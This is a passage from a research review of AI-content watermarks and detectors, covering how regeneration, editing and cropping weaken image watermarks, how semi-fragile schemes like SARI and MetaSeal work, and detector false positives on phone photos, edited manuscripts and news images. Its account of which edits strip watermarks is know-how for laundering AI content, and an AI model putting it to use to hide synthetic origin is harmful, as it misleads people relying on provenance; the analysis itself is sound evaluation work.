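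The proof also assumes that the mark changes the picture only slightly and that the editor adds a lot of noise. Marks built into generation can escape the first condition by shaping the picture's overall structure. Abud and colleagues found that two such marks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, survived regeneration much better than marks added to finished pictures. Regeneration flipped an average of 37% of the added marks' bits in the smallest images and 31% in the largest, where 50% would leave nothing of the mark. These averages combine two AI image editors with harsher kinds of regeneration, so everyday editing alone may do less damage. Training also helps. Robust-Wide, which was designed to withstand instruction-based edits, was the most consistently robust of the added marks.

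Qi and colleagues argue that even a small edit may damage a watermark, because an editor asked to remove one blemish processes the whole picture and may re-create pixels far from it. They also distinguish three situations by the user's purpose. In the first, a user edits for looks and loses the watermark by accident. In the second, a user suspects that editing weakens watermarks, so they pick a popular editor and a plausible instruction. In the third, an attacker directly targets the watermark decoder.

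As with compression, the first two can produce identical files. Gu and colleagues recommend treating a missing watermark as "ambiguous rather than exculpatory" when a picture may have been processed with such a tool.

### Semi-fragile marks

A semi-fragile watermark survives a chosen set of changes and breaks under others, so its failure should indicate which kind of change occurred. Maeno, Sun and colleagues (2006) explain in *New Semi-Fragile Image Authentication Watermarking Techniques Using Random Bias and Nonuniform Quantization* that this is difficult because compression and tampering both change pixel values, but the mark should react only to tampering.

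Ching-Yung Lin and Shih-Fu Chang solved this for JPEG with a property of JPEG itself. Their system, SARI (2001), grew out of the following scheme:

1. A program splits the picture into the same blocks as JPEG and computes the frequency components of each, called DCT coefficients.
2. A secret key sorts the blocks into pairs.
3. For each pair, the program compares the two coefficients at the same position and records which one is larger.
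4. It signs these records and stores them separately, or hides them in the picture as a watermark.
5. A checker later repeats the comparisons and looks for any that have reversed.

JPEG compression cannot reverse the order of two coefficients, because it divides both by the same step size, rounds the results and multiplies them back. For example, 37 and 22 become 40 and 20 with a step of 10, and 50 and 0 with a step of 50. Rounding can create a tie, as when 24 and 22 both become 20 with a step of 10, so the checker accepts ties. It also needs a small margin, because decoding a JPEG rounds the pixels to whole numbers, which can slightly change nearly equal coefficients.

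Replacing part of the picture can reverse a comparison. If someone pastes a new face over the first block, its coefficient might drop from 37 to 5, below 22. A single comparison would keep its order by chance about half the time, so the scheme makes several. Ten independent comparisons would all keep their order by chance about once in 1,000 cases.

The program hides the records in the picture using values that a checker can recover after compression. It picks a step larger than any that permitted compression will use, say 20, and moves selected coefficients to multiples of it, with odd multiples for 1 and even multiples for 0. A coefficient of 60 is three times 20, so it stores a 1. If JPEG then uses a step of 16, the 60 becomes 64, and the nearest multiple of 20 is still 60. If JPEG uses a much larger step of 48, the 60 becomes 48, the nearest multiple of 20 is 40, and the checker reads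 a 0. The designer's choice of step therefore determines how much compression the mark will survive.

Columbia University, where Lin and Chang worked, says their marks can tell acceptable manipulations from malicious attacks "such as cropping and replacement". But newspaper picture editors also crop pictures to fit a column. Resizing also breaks the comparisons between blocks because it moves the block boundaries, even though it doesn't change what the picture shows. A broken semi-fragile mark therefore shows that the picture was changed in a way that was not on the designer's list of acceptable changes. Whether such a change is suspicious depends on how well the list matches what honest people do with pictures.

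The record also misses changes that keep the coefficients in the same order, because it stores which one was larger but not by how much. Maeno and colleagues proposed adding a random bias and uneven rounding steps to improve on Lin and Chang's method.

### MetaSeal and the cost of exactness

*MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes the permitted changes depend on what a picture shows. It writes a short caption for the image and signs it with the owner's private key. It puts the caption and signature in a QR code, which it hides in the picture with an invertible neural network, one that can run in reverse. Anyone can extract the code and check the signature with the owner's public key. A forger can't move a valid mark to an unrelated picture, because the caption would not match.

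Unlike the bit counts described earlier, a digital signature has to be exactly right. If each of its 512 bits had a 1% chance of flipping, all of them would survive only about 0.6% of the time. The QR code makes this workable because its error correction keeps it readable when some of its squares are damaged.

Zhou and colleagues tested pictures of 512 × 512 pixels and found these limits:

| Change | When verification still worked |
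|---|---|
| Brightness | Between about 20% and 110% of the original |
| Blur | Standard deviation below 0.7 |
| Added noise | Variance below 0.05 |
| JPEG compression | Quality above 84 |
| Resizing | Always when enlarging up to twofold, less often when shrinking |
| Random cropping | 97% of images after a 5% crop, 83% after a 25% crop |

MetaSeal's limits are tight for pictures that people share online. To imitate a social media post, Abud and colleagues add noise and a colour filter, then compress the picture at JPEG quality 50. MetaSeal's mark would probably not survive that, or a messaging app that shrinks and recompresses the picture. The brightness limit is less firm than it looks, since one example at 120% brightness still had a readable code.

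They accept weak robustness deliberately, because a mark that tolerates more changes also verifies on more altered pictures, which makes it easier to attribute a doctored image to someone who never made it. They consider such forgery worse than removal, because a company could be blamed for a harmful picture that its model did not produce, while a removed mark only leaves the source unknown. That ranking makes sense for proving authorship, but it makes the mark much less useful for finding disguised AI content, which the mark can't identify once it has been removed. In their test, regeneration made the code unreadable.

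MetaSeal also reduces picture quality somewhat. On one photograph collection, its marked images had a PSNR (a measure of closeness to the original) of 34.4 decibels, against 40.4 for RivaGAN, which carries a far smaller message. A vague caption might fit other pictures, but a detailed one needs a denser QR code, which survived less processing.

Edits to the picture leave visible damage in the extracted code, so an examiner can see that something changed and roughly where. Changing more than about 10% of the pixels often makes the code unreadable. Retouching a wedding photograph and forging a crowd scene by adding a person could both cause that kind of damage. Zhou and colleagues list making a watermark robust to some benign changes but sensitive to others as an unsolved problem.

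### Real photographs that carry the mark

No detection threshold can prevent one kind of watermark false positive. If a photographer uses an AI tool to erase a lamp post from a real photograph, and the tool watermarks its output, the edited photograph carries a genuine watermark. A website that treats the watermark as proof of AI generation will then label it AI-made.

As a hypothetical example, a decoder with a false positive rate of 0.01% would report a watermark in about 100 of a million real photographs by chance. If the owners of 1% of the photographs had made a small repair with an AI tool that adds a watermark, and the marks survived, another 10,000 would carry a real one. A stricter threshold could remove nearly all of the 100 chance detections, but it would leave the 10,000 because their marks are real. Classifying those photographs as AI-made would still be an error, since the mark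 shows only that an AI tool processed the file.

Many of the neural marks that Abud and colleagues tested spread across the entire picture, so a repaired corner can give as strong a signal as a fully generated scene. Gu and colleagues point out that a mark added after editing belongs to the edited content, not the original source. If a camera photograph and an AI image from an unmarked generator went through the same editor, both could come out with the same mark, and the decoder could not tell them apart.

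Text has the same problem. In the last row of the dilution table, a text with 200 watermarked words among 600 of the author's own scores 4.1, just above the threshold. Those 200 words might be a paragraph she wrote herself and had an LLM polish. The test would then correctly find a watermark in an essay that is three quarters untouched and contains only her own ideas.

Laws that require robust marks on AI output could make such cases more common, because robust marks also stay on lightly edited photographs. Better marks could reduce the problem. Some newer methods, such as Watermark Anything, can mark only part of a picture, so an editing tool could mark only the area it changed. Cao and colleagues note that a watermark's message can also carry a policy tag. A company could use one message for pictures its model generated and another for pictures it edited, and the decoder could report which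 matched better. The message still wouldn't show how much the tool changed, and it would help the photographer only if the website showed whether the picture was generated or edited.

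## Error rates on real photographs and manuscripts

Researchers can also measure false positive rates on content that people made and processed for their own reasons, rather than applying a chosen operation themselves. They choose a date or source that rules out AI generation, so every item a detector flags is a false positive. For text, the usual cut-off is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Later text is less suitable because authors may have polished it with AI, which greatly raised flag rates in the experiment by Karr and colleagues. For photographs, researchers rely on the metadata that cameras write into files.

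This design captures the mix of processing that people use, but it rarely shows which step caused a flag, because usually only the final file survives. The labels can also be wrong, because anyone can copy camera metadata into another file, and an old text may have gone through machine translation.

These collections contain no known cases of laundering, so they can show how often a detector flags honest content but not how often it flags laundered content. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both rates.

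### Nearly a million smartphone photographs

Von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, started from re-LAION-5B, a public index of about 5.5 billion web images. They kept large images whose metadata named one of 36 phone manufacturers, then removed 99,809 files that looked like screenshots, drawings, logos or documents, leaving 935,399 photographs. From a random sample of 10,000, balanced by manufacturer, they scored the 9,115 they could still download and process. They used eleven published detectors and their own variant of one of them, RIGID, with the original trained weights where available. They ran one slow detector, DIRE, on only 738 photographs.

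The collection has no AI images, so the researchers measured AUC separately on 10,000 images from a 2026 detection competition, of which 6,390 were AI-made. No detector exceeded an AUC of 0.624, and five did worse than guessing. A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain these results, because the same software mostly reproduced published results on an older test collection.

Several of these detectors were trained on the output of much older generators. The twelve did not include Xu and colleagues' 2026 detector, which did far better on 24 other collections.

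### Why the threshold drives the result

To count false positives on the phone photographs, von Stryk and Keuper set each detector's threshold where its false positive and false negative rates were equal on a set of real and AI images. They set the thresholds once with images from ProGAN, a generator from 2018, and once with the competition images, and applied both to the same photographs.

| Detector | AUC on the 2026 images | Phone photographs flagged, threshold from ProGAN images | Phone photographs flagged, threshold from 2026 images |
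|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| IAPL | 0.505 | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| CLIP-Raising-the-Bar | 0.517 | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| AIDE | 0.417 | 44.6% | 83.1% |
| AEROBLADE | 0.587 | 94.6% | 51.5% |

The first five detectors in the table look usable with the older threshold, since each flags at most 11% of the photographs. With the newer threshold, the same detectors flag between 17% and 91% of the same photographs.

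Suppose a detector scores real photographs between 10 and 40 and images from an old generator above 80. A threshold of 60 separates them perfectly. Images from a new generator look more natural and score between 15 and 45. To make the false positive rate equal the miss rate, the threshold must now drop to about 28, in the middle of the photographs' scores, so the detector flags many photographs. A threshold of 60 would still flag none, but it would miss every image from the new generator. Von Stryk and Keuper call this calibration drift.

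At the older threshold, UnivFD flags only 0.2% of phone photographs, but it also detects almost none of the AI images in the 2026 set. Similarly, SAFE's accuracy on real images rose after forwarding because it had almost stopped flagging anything.

The rates in the last column partly follow from the rule for choosing the threshold, which equalises a detector's two error rates. A detector that is no better than guessing can meet this rule only by flagging about half of the real images. With an AUC of 0.6, it would still flag roughly 43% if its scores follow bell-shaped curves. UnivFD's 39.1% on phone photographs is therefore close to what the rule would produce on any real images. The results for IAPL and Effort are more informative about phone photographs, because their rates of about 90% are well above the half expected from the rule. These two detectors scored phone photographs as more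 AI-like than the competition's real images, while CNNDetection scored them as less AI-like.

Few newsrooms or platforms would choose a threshold this way, because a false accusation usually harms them more than a missed AI image. Von Stryk and Keuper also tested stricter thresholds. When they let each detector flag 5% of the competition's real images, none caught more than 13.5% of the AI images. At 1%, none caught more than 3.8%. Stricter thresholds can protect photographers from these detectors, but they make the detectors nearly useless.

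### Processing inside the phone

Phones do much of their processing before the owner sees a picture. They merge several exposures, remove noise and sharpen detail, often with neural networks related to those in image generators. Keuper and Keuper (2025) argued in *Deepfakes*, a position paper, that detectors would therefore mistake ordinary phone pictures for AI images, much as neural compression misled the detectors tested on JPEG AI. They also noted that researchers rarely test detectors on such pictures. Eight of the 15 collections they reviewed took real images from ImageNet, which dates from 2009.

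Their own tests were small. Six detectors did about as well on 1,000 iPhone pictures from the web as on standard benchmarks, apart from DIRE, which got every one wrong. They then took a few dozen pictures with an iPhone 13 mini and an iPhone 15 Pro. One frequency-based detector classified all the iPhone 13 mini pictures taken in good light as real, but only half of those taken in poor light, when phones enhance pictures more. It classified none of the iPhone 15 Pro pictures as real. However, another detector did slightly better in poor light than in good.

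Keuper and Keuper attribute the errors to enhancement, but file format is another possible cause. They saved their own pictures as RAW files, which usually store sensor data before most of the phone's processing and without JPEG compression. Detectors that treat JPEG compression as a sign of authenticity might flag these files simply because they lack it. File format cannot explain the difference in results between good and poor light, but the stronger sensor noise in dim scenes might.

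*LAION-Mobile* partly tested this argument at scale, and Janis Keuper worked on both papers. Von Stryk and Keuper sorted phones by how much neural processing they apply, based on manufacturers' descriptions. If heavier processing caused false positives, detectors should have flagged a larger share of pictures from the heaviest group than from phones with none. Only two of the twelve detectors did. Four flagged a significantly smaller share, by 49 percentage points for Tiny-LaDeDa and 39 for AIDE, and six showed no clear difference.

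Von Stryk and Keuper suggest that newer phones remove sensor noise that some detectors mistake for a generator's traces, but they warn that the comparison shows only correlation. Lighting had little effect on most detectors, but AIDE's false positive rate was 24.6 points higher in very low light.

The result does not settle whether today's phones cause false positives, because the sample contains almost no photographs from them. The heavy-processing group consists of phones released from 2018 to 2020, such as the iPhone XS and iPhone 12. Only 212 of the 675,816 photographs whose phone model has a known release year came from models released in 2021 or later. Most of the collection comes from phones of the mid-2010s. The sample probably also under-represents pictures from social media, since many platforms strip the metadata that the collection requires.

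According to *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026), phone manufacturers are starting to put generative models into their camera software for digital zoom and night photography, and these models can invent detail. Most of it is harmless for now, such as sharper edges and textures, but some can change what a picture means.

Phone processing makes it harder to define a real photograph. Von Stryk and Keuper count a picture as real if a camera captured a physical scene, however the phone processed it afterwards. This definition works for noise removal. But if a phone's zoom generates the lettering on a distant sign, the picture still counts as real even though its most important detail may be false.

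Keuper and Keuper propose that "fake" should depend on whether someone altered an image with harmful intent, because algorithms now process almost every picture. Their definition matches what most people worry about, but no detector can apply it. They acknowledge that intentions are hard to infer from an image alone and that the same alteration can be harmless in one picture and deceptive in another. They also suggest that detectors may be the wrong solution.

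### Manuscripts before and after professional editing

An editing company's archive can provide both the original and the processed version of a text. *Style as a Confound* draws on 135,389 documents that customers sent to Wordvice, an English editing service, between 2018 and 2025. Non-native English speakers wrote the originals, and native speakers edited them. About half were academic manuscripts, and most of the rest were admissions essays. Because each pair has the same author and content, a change in the detector's result comes from the editing.

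Wordvice's customers submitted 104,752 of the documents from 2018 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT. These are false positive rates for some of the 13 detectors on documents from that period:

| Detector | Original | After professional editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
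| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same human editing made Fast-DetectGPT flag more documents and MAGE, a trained classifier, flag fewer. Hiring an editor could make an author more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector a journal used. In another set of results in the paper, also for documents from before ChatGPT, the share MAGE flagged fell from 21.9% to 8.9%. The paper does not explain why the two sets differ, but in both, MAGE flagged fewer documents after editing.

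Heavier editing usually moved the scores further. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.032 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.214 in the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes, so it is a poor guide to how a particular manuscript's score will change.

The extreme rates at the top of the table are again largely due to the threshold. The detectors score text on different scales, so the researchers converted the scores to a common scale and flagged everything above 0.5. For the detector that uses average log-likelihood, which flagged 99.8% of the originals, this meant flagging any text with a perplexity below about 148. Ordinary English usually has a much lower perplexity. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured human essays with a recent language model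 and found typical perplexities of about 12 for English learners and 20 for American schoolchildren. A threshold of 148 would label nearly all of those essays as AI-generated.

*Style as a Confound* acknowledges that its absolute rates depend on the threshold, but states that the changes after editing do not. Changes in score don't depend on the threshold, but changes in the false positive rate do, because they count only documents that cross it. A detector that already flags every document cannot flag more after editing. The 100% figure therefore shows that a badly placed threshold can make a detector useless, but reveals little about how the detector would perform with a better one.

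Gahye Jeong, one of the three researchers, works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in showing that professional editing can affect detectors without any use of AI. The company's rules ban AI rewriting but allow AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors, and readers have to rely on its assurance that editors complied. The study has no AI-written documents, so it cannot show whether MAGE flagged fewer edited manuscripts because editing helped it recognise human writing or because editing makes it more likely to classify any text as human, including AI text. The 13 detectors do not include the commercial products that many universities use.

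### Non-native writers

Concern that detectors are biased against non-native writers grew out of *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). Seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61% of 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. They flagged only about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

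Liang and colleagues attributed the difference in flag rates to plain vocabulary, which lowers perplexity. In one test, they asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the average flag rate rose from about 5% to 57%. They acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old model. The two groups also differed in age as well as native language, since the American writers were about 14 and the non-native test-takers were probably adults or nearly so.

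Al Ali and colleagues tested the same English essays with Plagramme, a commercial detector. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, a narrower gap than before. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with how predictable the essays were, so plain vocabulary may not explain the remaining flags.

Al Ali and colleagues also tested Czech, where non-native writers' essays were less predictable than native speakers' essays. Grammar and spelling mistakes make a text harder for a language model to predict, and Czech grammar is easy to get wrong. The detector Plagramme flagged 2% of the non-native essays and 1% of the comparable native ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers found no consistent bias in the two detectors they trained themselves, but these performed poorly outside their training material. One flagged 80% of Czech thesis abstracts from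 2020 and 2021, while Plagramme flagged 4% of them.

The other home-made detector correctly recognised 71.6% of essays by Czech schoolchildren as human-written, but only 42.4% after the researchers replaced non-breaking spaces with regular ones. A non-breaking space looks the same as a regular one but keeps two words on the same line. Copying an essay into another program could make the same replacement, so ordinary reformatting can turn a correct verdict into a false positive.

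Larger studies also suggest that bias against non-native writers depends on the detector. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) cites work on a large collection of essays in which carefully built detectors did not necessarily disadvantage non-native speakers. Hao, a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, took part in that work. Those detectors had the advantage of fixed essay questions and supervised writing, which a general-purpose detector does not have.

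### Commercial detectors and the number of essays

The evidence on current commercial detectors is more reassuring. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants from 2020 to 2022 had at most a day to use ChatGPT before the deadline. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who took an English test.

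The rates depended heavily on whether "Mixed" labels counted as flags and whether Isley and colleagues counted essays or applicants, each of whom submitted five essays. The table gives the lowest and highest rates over the three years.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
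| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

If a detector wrongly flags 2.8% of essays independently and each applicant submits five, about 13% of applicants (1 − 0.972⁵) will have at least one flagged essay. The actual figure was 11.9%, probably because some applicants had more than one flagged essay. A university that treated "Mixed" as a violation would have wrongly suspected almost one in eight applicants in 2022, even though the detector was right about more than 97% of their essays.

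These detectors had fewer false positives on work by professional authors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested 495 passages that 99 well-known writers published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Even if the 495 passages were independent, the true error rate for Pangram and GPTZero could be as high as about 0.6%, and the uncertainty is somewhat greater because several passages came from each author. UnivFD avoided false positives by flagging almost nothing, but Pangram and GPTZero missed at most 1% of AI passages written from a basic prompt and about 10% of those that imitated a particular author.

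Open-source detectors can do much worse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports that some misclassified up to 78% of human text, while Pangram's error rates were close to zero. This helps explain why *Style as a Confound*, which used publicly available detectors, found much higher false positive rates than Isley and colleagues did.

Isley and colleagues also used their old essays to choose which labels to trust, keeping only those that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average before ChatGPT. Any institution with an archive can do the same with its own material, which is safer than relying on a rate that a vendor measured on other kinds of writing.

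Such a check goes out of date because the content that detectors must judge keeps changing. Hao trained detectors on essays from several OpenAI models. Detectors trained on GPT-4 essays and similar ones generally achieved an AUC above 0.8 on each other's material, but did poorly on essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini. Training on essays from all the models fixed the problem. Human writing changes too, so an archive from 2022 cannot show how often a detector will wrongly flag essays by students who grew up reading AI text. Supervised exams can provide newer essays of known human origin, especially if the exam software records keystrokes, but students write them under time pressure and without the editing that most manuscripts receive.

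## Platform labels and public cases

The photographs and manuscripts behind those error rates were mostly undisputed. A public case begins when someone relies on a label or a detector's verdict and someone else objects, and a journalist or the company then works out what happened to the file. These cases can show that a failure occurs and often which step caused it, which large collections rarely reveal. They cannot show how often it occurs, because people report the labels that annoy them and the accusations that spread, and nobody counts the photographs that a platform handled correctly.

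### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts on its platforms "Made with AI", based on "industry standard" signals that editing software and generators write into files. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by the photography site PetaPixel. Changing a "tiny speck" with generative fill, a Photoshop tool that replaces a selected area with AI-made pixels, triggered the label. The signal was accurate because an AI tool had made some of the pixels, but the label described the whole picture as "Made with AI".

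Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found Instagram's "Made with AI" label on a picture he had taken on film at a basketball game 40 years earlier. According to The Verge's *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'*, he guessed that using Adobe's cropping tool and flattening the image had triggered it.

On 1 July 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info". In a statement reprinted in PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024), the company conceded that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations" and that retouching tools had triggered them. The change was mostly in the wording. According to Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash*, users who tapped the new label still saw the phrase "made with AI", now with a longer explanation. PetaPixel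 objected that the system would still seem to punish photographers who use Photoshop more than people who generate whole pictures.

The label has since become vaguer. EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* gives the current text as "Content in this post may have been modified with AI", which is true of both a photograph with one speck retouched and a wholly generated scene. Meta distinguishes more finely in advertisements made with its own generative features, where it does not add "AI info" for minor changes such as resizing or colour correction. It knows what its own tools did, but for a photograph from elsewhere it depends on what another company's software recorded.

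### YouTube's enhancement of Shorts

By June 2025 YouTube was running enhancement software on some of its short videos, called Shorts, without telling the people who uploaded them. Rick Beato, a music YouTuber with over five million subscribers, told the BBC that in recent videos "it almost seemed like I was wearing makeup", according to PPC Land's *YouTube secretly uses AI to enhance videos without creator consent*. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users' Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) reports that another musician, Rhett Shull, compared the same video on YouTube and Instagram and found "an oil painting effect" on his face only in the YouTube version. He said that if he had come across the clip while scrolling, he would have thought it was AI-generated.

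YouTube confirmed the experiment on 20 August 2025. Its statement began "No GenAI, no upscaling", as quoted in RouteNote's *YouTube has been quietly editing creators' videos with AI*. It said the experiment used traditional machine learning to unblur and denoise videos, much as a smartphone does while recording. The difference between generative AI and traditional machine learning matters to engineers, but viewers saw only unnaturally smooth skin. According to Music AI's *YouTube Reverses Course on Secret AI Video Edits After Creator Backlash*, YouTube responded to complaints by promising creators a way to opt out.

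Shull's comparison makes the cause fairly clear, and YouTube's admission confirms it. However, the evidence that the clips looked synthetic comes from people who watched them, not from detectors. Detectors might also have erred, since denoising smooths away sensor noise too. According to the marketing software company Passionfruit, on 27 May 2026 YouTube began automatically labelling videos in which its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator did not disclose. Those systems may have to assess clips that YouTube's own software has already smoothed.

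### Signals that one platform reads and another ignores

Platforms also often fail to label content that is entirely AI-made, even when nobody has tried to remove anything from it. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025, and the platforms labelled only 169 of them. Its second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), used more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and found that every platform except Instagram had improved.

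The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, explained many of the failures. OpenAI, Google and Meta all use the same IPTC vocabulary to label an image as AI-made. OpenAI and Google put the label inside a C2PA record, using different versions of the C2PA standard, while Meta puts it in an ordinary metadata field.

| Platform | AI items labelled, March 2026 | Which signals it appeared to use |
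|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records, but not the ordinary field |
| Pinterest | 67% | The ordinary field and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's signals, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The ordinary field, but not C2PA records |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the output of two of the three companies, which would explain their identical scores. A Google image could therefore be labelled on LinkedIn but not on Pinterest, although both received an intact file. Indicator found that the device used for the upload could also affect the result.

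Unlike individual cases, the audits produce rates, but only for fresh files that the auditors uploaded themselves. The rates don't cover AI images that had already passed through several apps or real photographs that platforms wrongly label.

In a newer audit, published in August 2026 as *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 large providers of generative tools. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

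### News photographs sharpened with AI

In March 2026 several media outlets published a photograph of a US pilot, who had just parachuted from his jet, kneeling before a Kuwaiti man. The pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found Google's SynthID watermark in the file. As Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026) report in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, the fact-checkers then found an earlier copy on Telegram that matched exactly but was blurry, and verification tools classed it as real. A video showed the same scene, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. Somebody had probably sharpened the blurry picture with a Google tool. The watermark result was correct for the sharpened copy, but anyone who relied on it alone would have concluded that the scene never took place.

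AFP found the same watermark in a picture of a huge blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq. The original showed a much smaller fire and less smoke, so this AI edit misrepresented the event. Both edited pictures had the watermark, and only a comparison with the originals showed how much each edit mattered.

Sharpening an image can also create false evidence. In January 2026 federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot Alex Pretti, who was holding a phone. Someone enhanced a grainy still from a genuine video of the shooting, and some users thought the enhanced image showed a weapon in his hand. The enhancement also removed an agent's head, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). Genuine footage from 11 days before Pretti died surfaced later. It showed him breaking off a federal vehicle's tail light with a kick, and many users called it AI-generated.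 Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone* attributes this to distrust created by the earlier fakery. That is plausible, but users may have had political reasons to reject the video anyway.

On 12 July 2026, US senator Mitch McConnell's office answered rumours about his health with a photograph of him holding a newspaper. A user on X posted a sharp close-up of the newspaper, full of garbled text, and others took it as proof that the photograph was fake. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, enlarged the same corner in Photoshop and got only larger, blurrier text, because the picture measured 713 × 660 pixels. The original had not been edited, but an AI tool had generated the garbled lettering while sharpening the crop. The page layout matched that day's *Washington Post* sports section, which clearly showed a player's gold chains that the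 AI close-up had turned into grime on his neck.

Ordinary processing added to the suspicion. Users pointed to the blurred newsprint, which is normal at that distance and resolution after a camera compresses the picture. They also called a cropped copy on McConnell's website the "original" from 2023. For *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, McCullough (2026) consulted two forensic experts, who found no evidence of AI generation. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claims false the next day. One of the experts, Matthew Stamm, said nobody can prove when a photograph was taken once it has circulated online, because transmission can change the metadata. The correction therefore relies on the newspaper and the absence of earlier copies, since the file alone can't establish the date.

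### Accusations built on detector results

The McConnell accusers used an enhancement tool, but others have used detectors and forensic software, sometimes on the wrong file. On 9 March 2026, an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed that a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran was fabricated. It posted an error level analysis, which highlights parts of a picture that change differently under another round of JPEG compression. The thread drew over 600,000 views. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's interface. Instagram's processing and the screenshot had both altered the pixels. The newspaper defended the picture publicly, but many Iranians abroad had already accepted the claim.

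Heavy editing by the photographer can also make it easier to claim that a real picture is AI-generated. Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims of a strike on Tehran on 1 March 2026, and an X user posted supposed heatmaps as evidence that AI had made the pictures. One expert whom anlen and Alimardani consulted believed that the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated. Kouchari published the flat originals beside his heavily processed versions, showing the same people in the same positions, then deleted the post. A second photographer had captured the same scene seconds later, which is stronger evidence that the scene was real than any analysis of Kouchari's files.

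Real detectors can also misjudge lightly edited content. During the war, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours of his death. Users circulated a 96.9% "AI-generated" score from the detector Hive as proof that he had died. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background.

Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested such edits in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, using 15 authentic images related to the war. They asked AI tools to improve the lighting and blur the background in one set of copies, and to change the meaning of another, for example by adding a missile strike.

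| Detector | Originals flagged | Lightly retouched copies flagged | Copies with changed meaning flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The audit gives two inconsistent figures for Hive's last result. With either figure, the two detectors that tolerated retouching best also missed the most forgeries. The test included only 15 originals, so a detector with no false positives in it could still wrongly flag as many as one in six real photographs.

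The companies disagreed about what counts as an error. ScamAI's co-founder said that its model is designed to classify a real picture with an AI filter as manipulated. Sightengine's founder said that its basic model targets fully generated or heavily edited pictures. ZeroGPT's chief executive acknowledged that resizing and compression can lead it to flag real images. A website visitor who sees only the label "AI-generated" cannot tell which of these policies produced it.

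### When a crop hid the origin

Ordinary edits can remove the evidence that an image is AI-generated. In July 2026 Reuters generated 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image and submitted them to Meta's public detector, which reads the company's invisible watermark. The detector recognised all 40, but after Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size, it failed to verify 22 of them (55%) (Reuters, on GDN Online). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can remove the signal (EBU Spotlight, 2026).

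These crops were heavy, but not unusual for a profile picture or a detail from a larger scene. Reuters knew the origin of every image, so the test shows that cropping caused the failures. However, nobody could tell from the negative result alone why a picture had been cropped.

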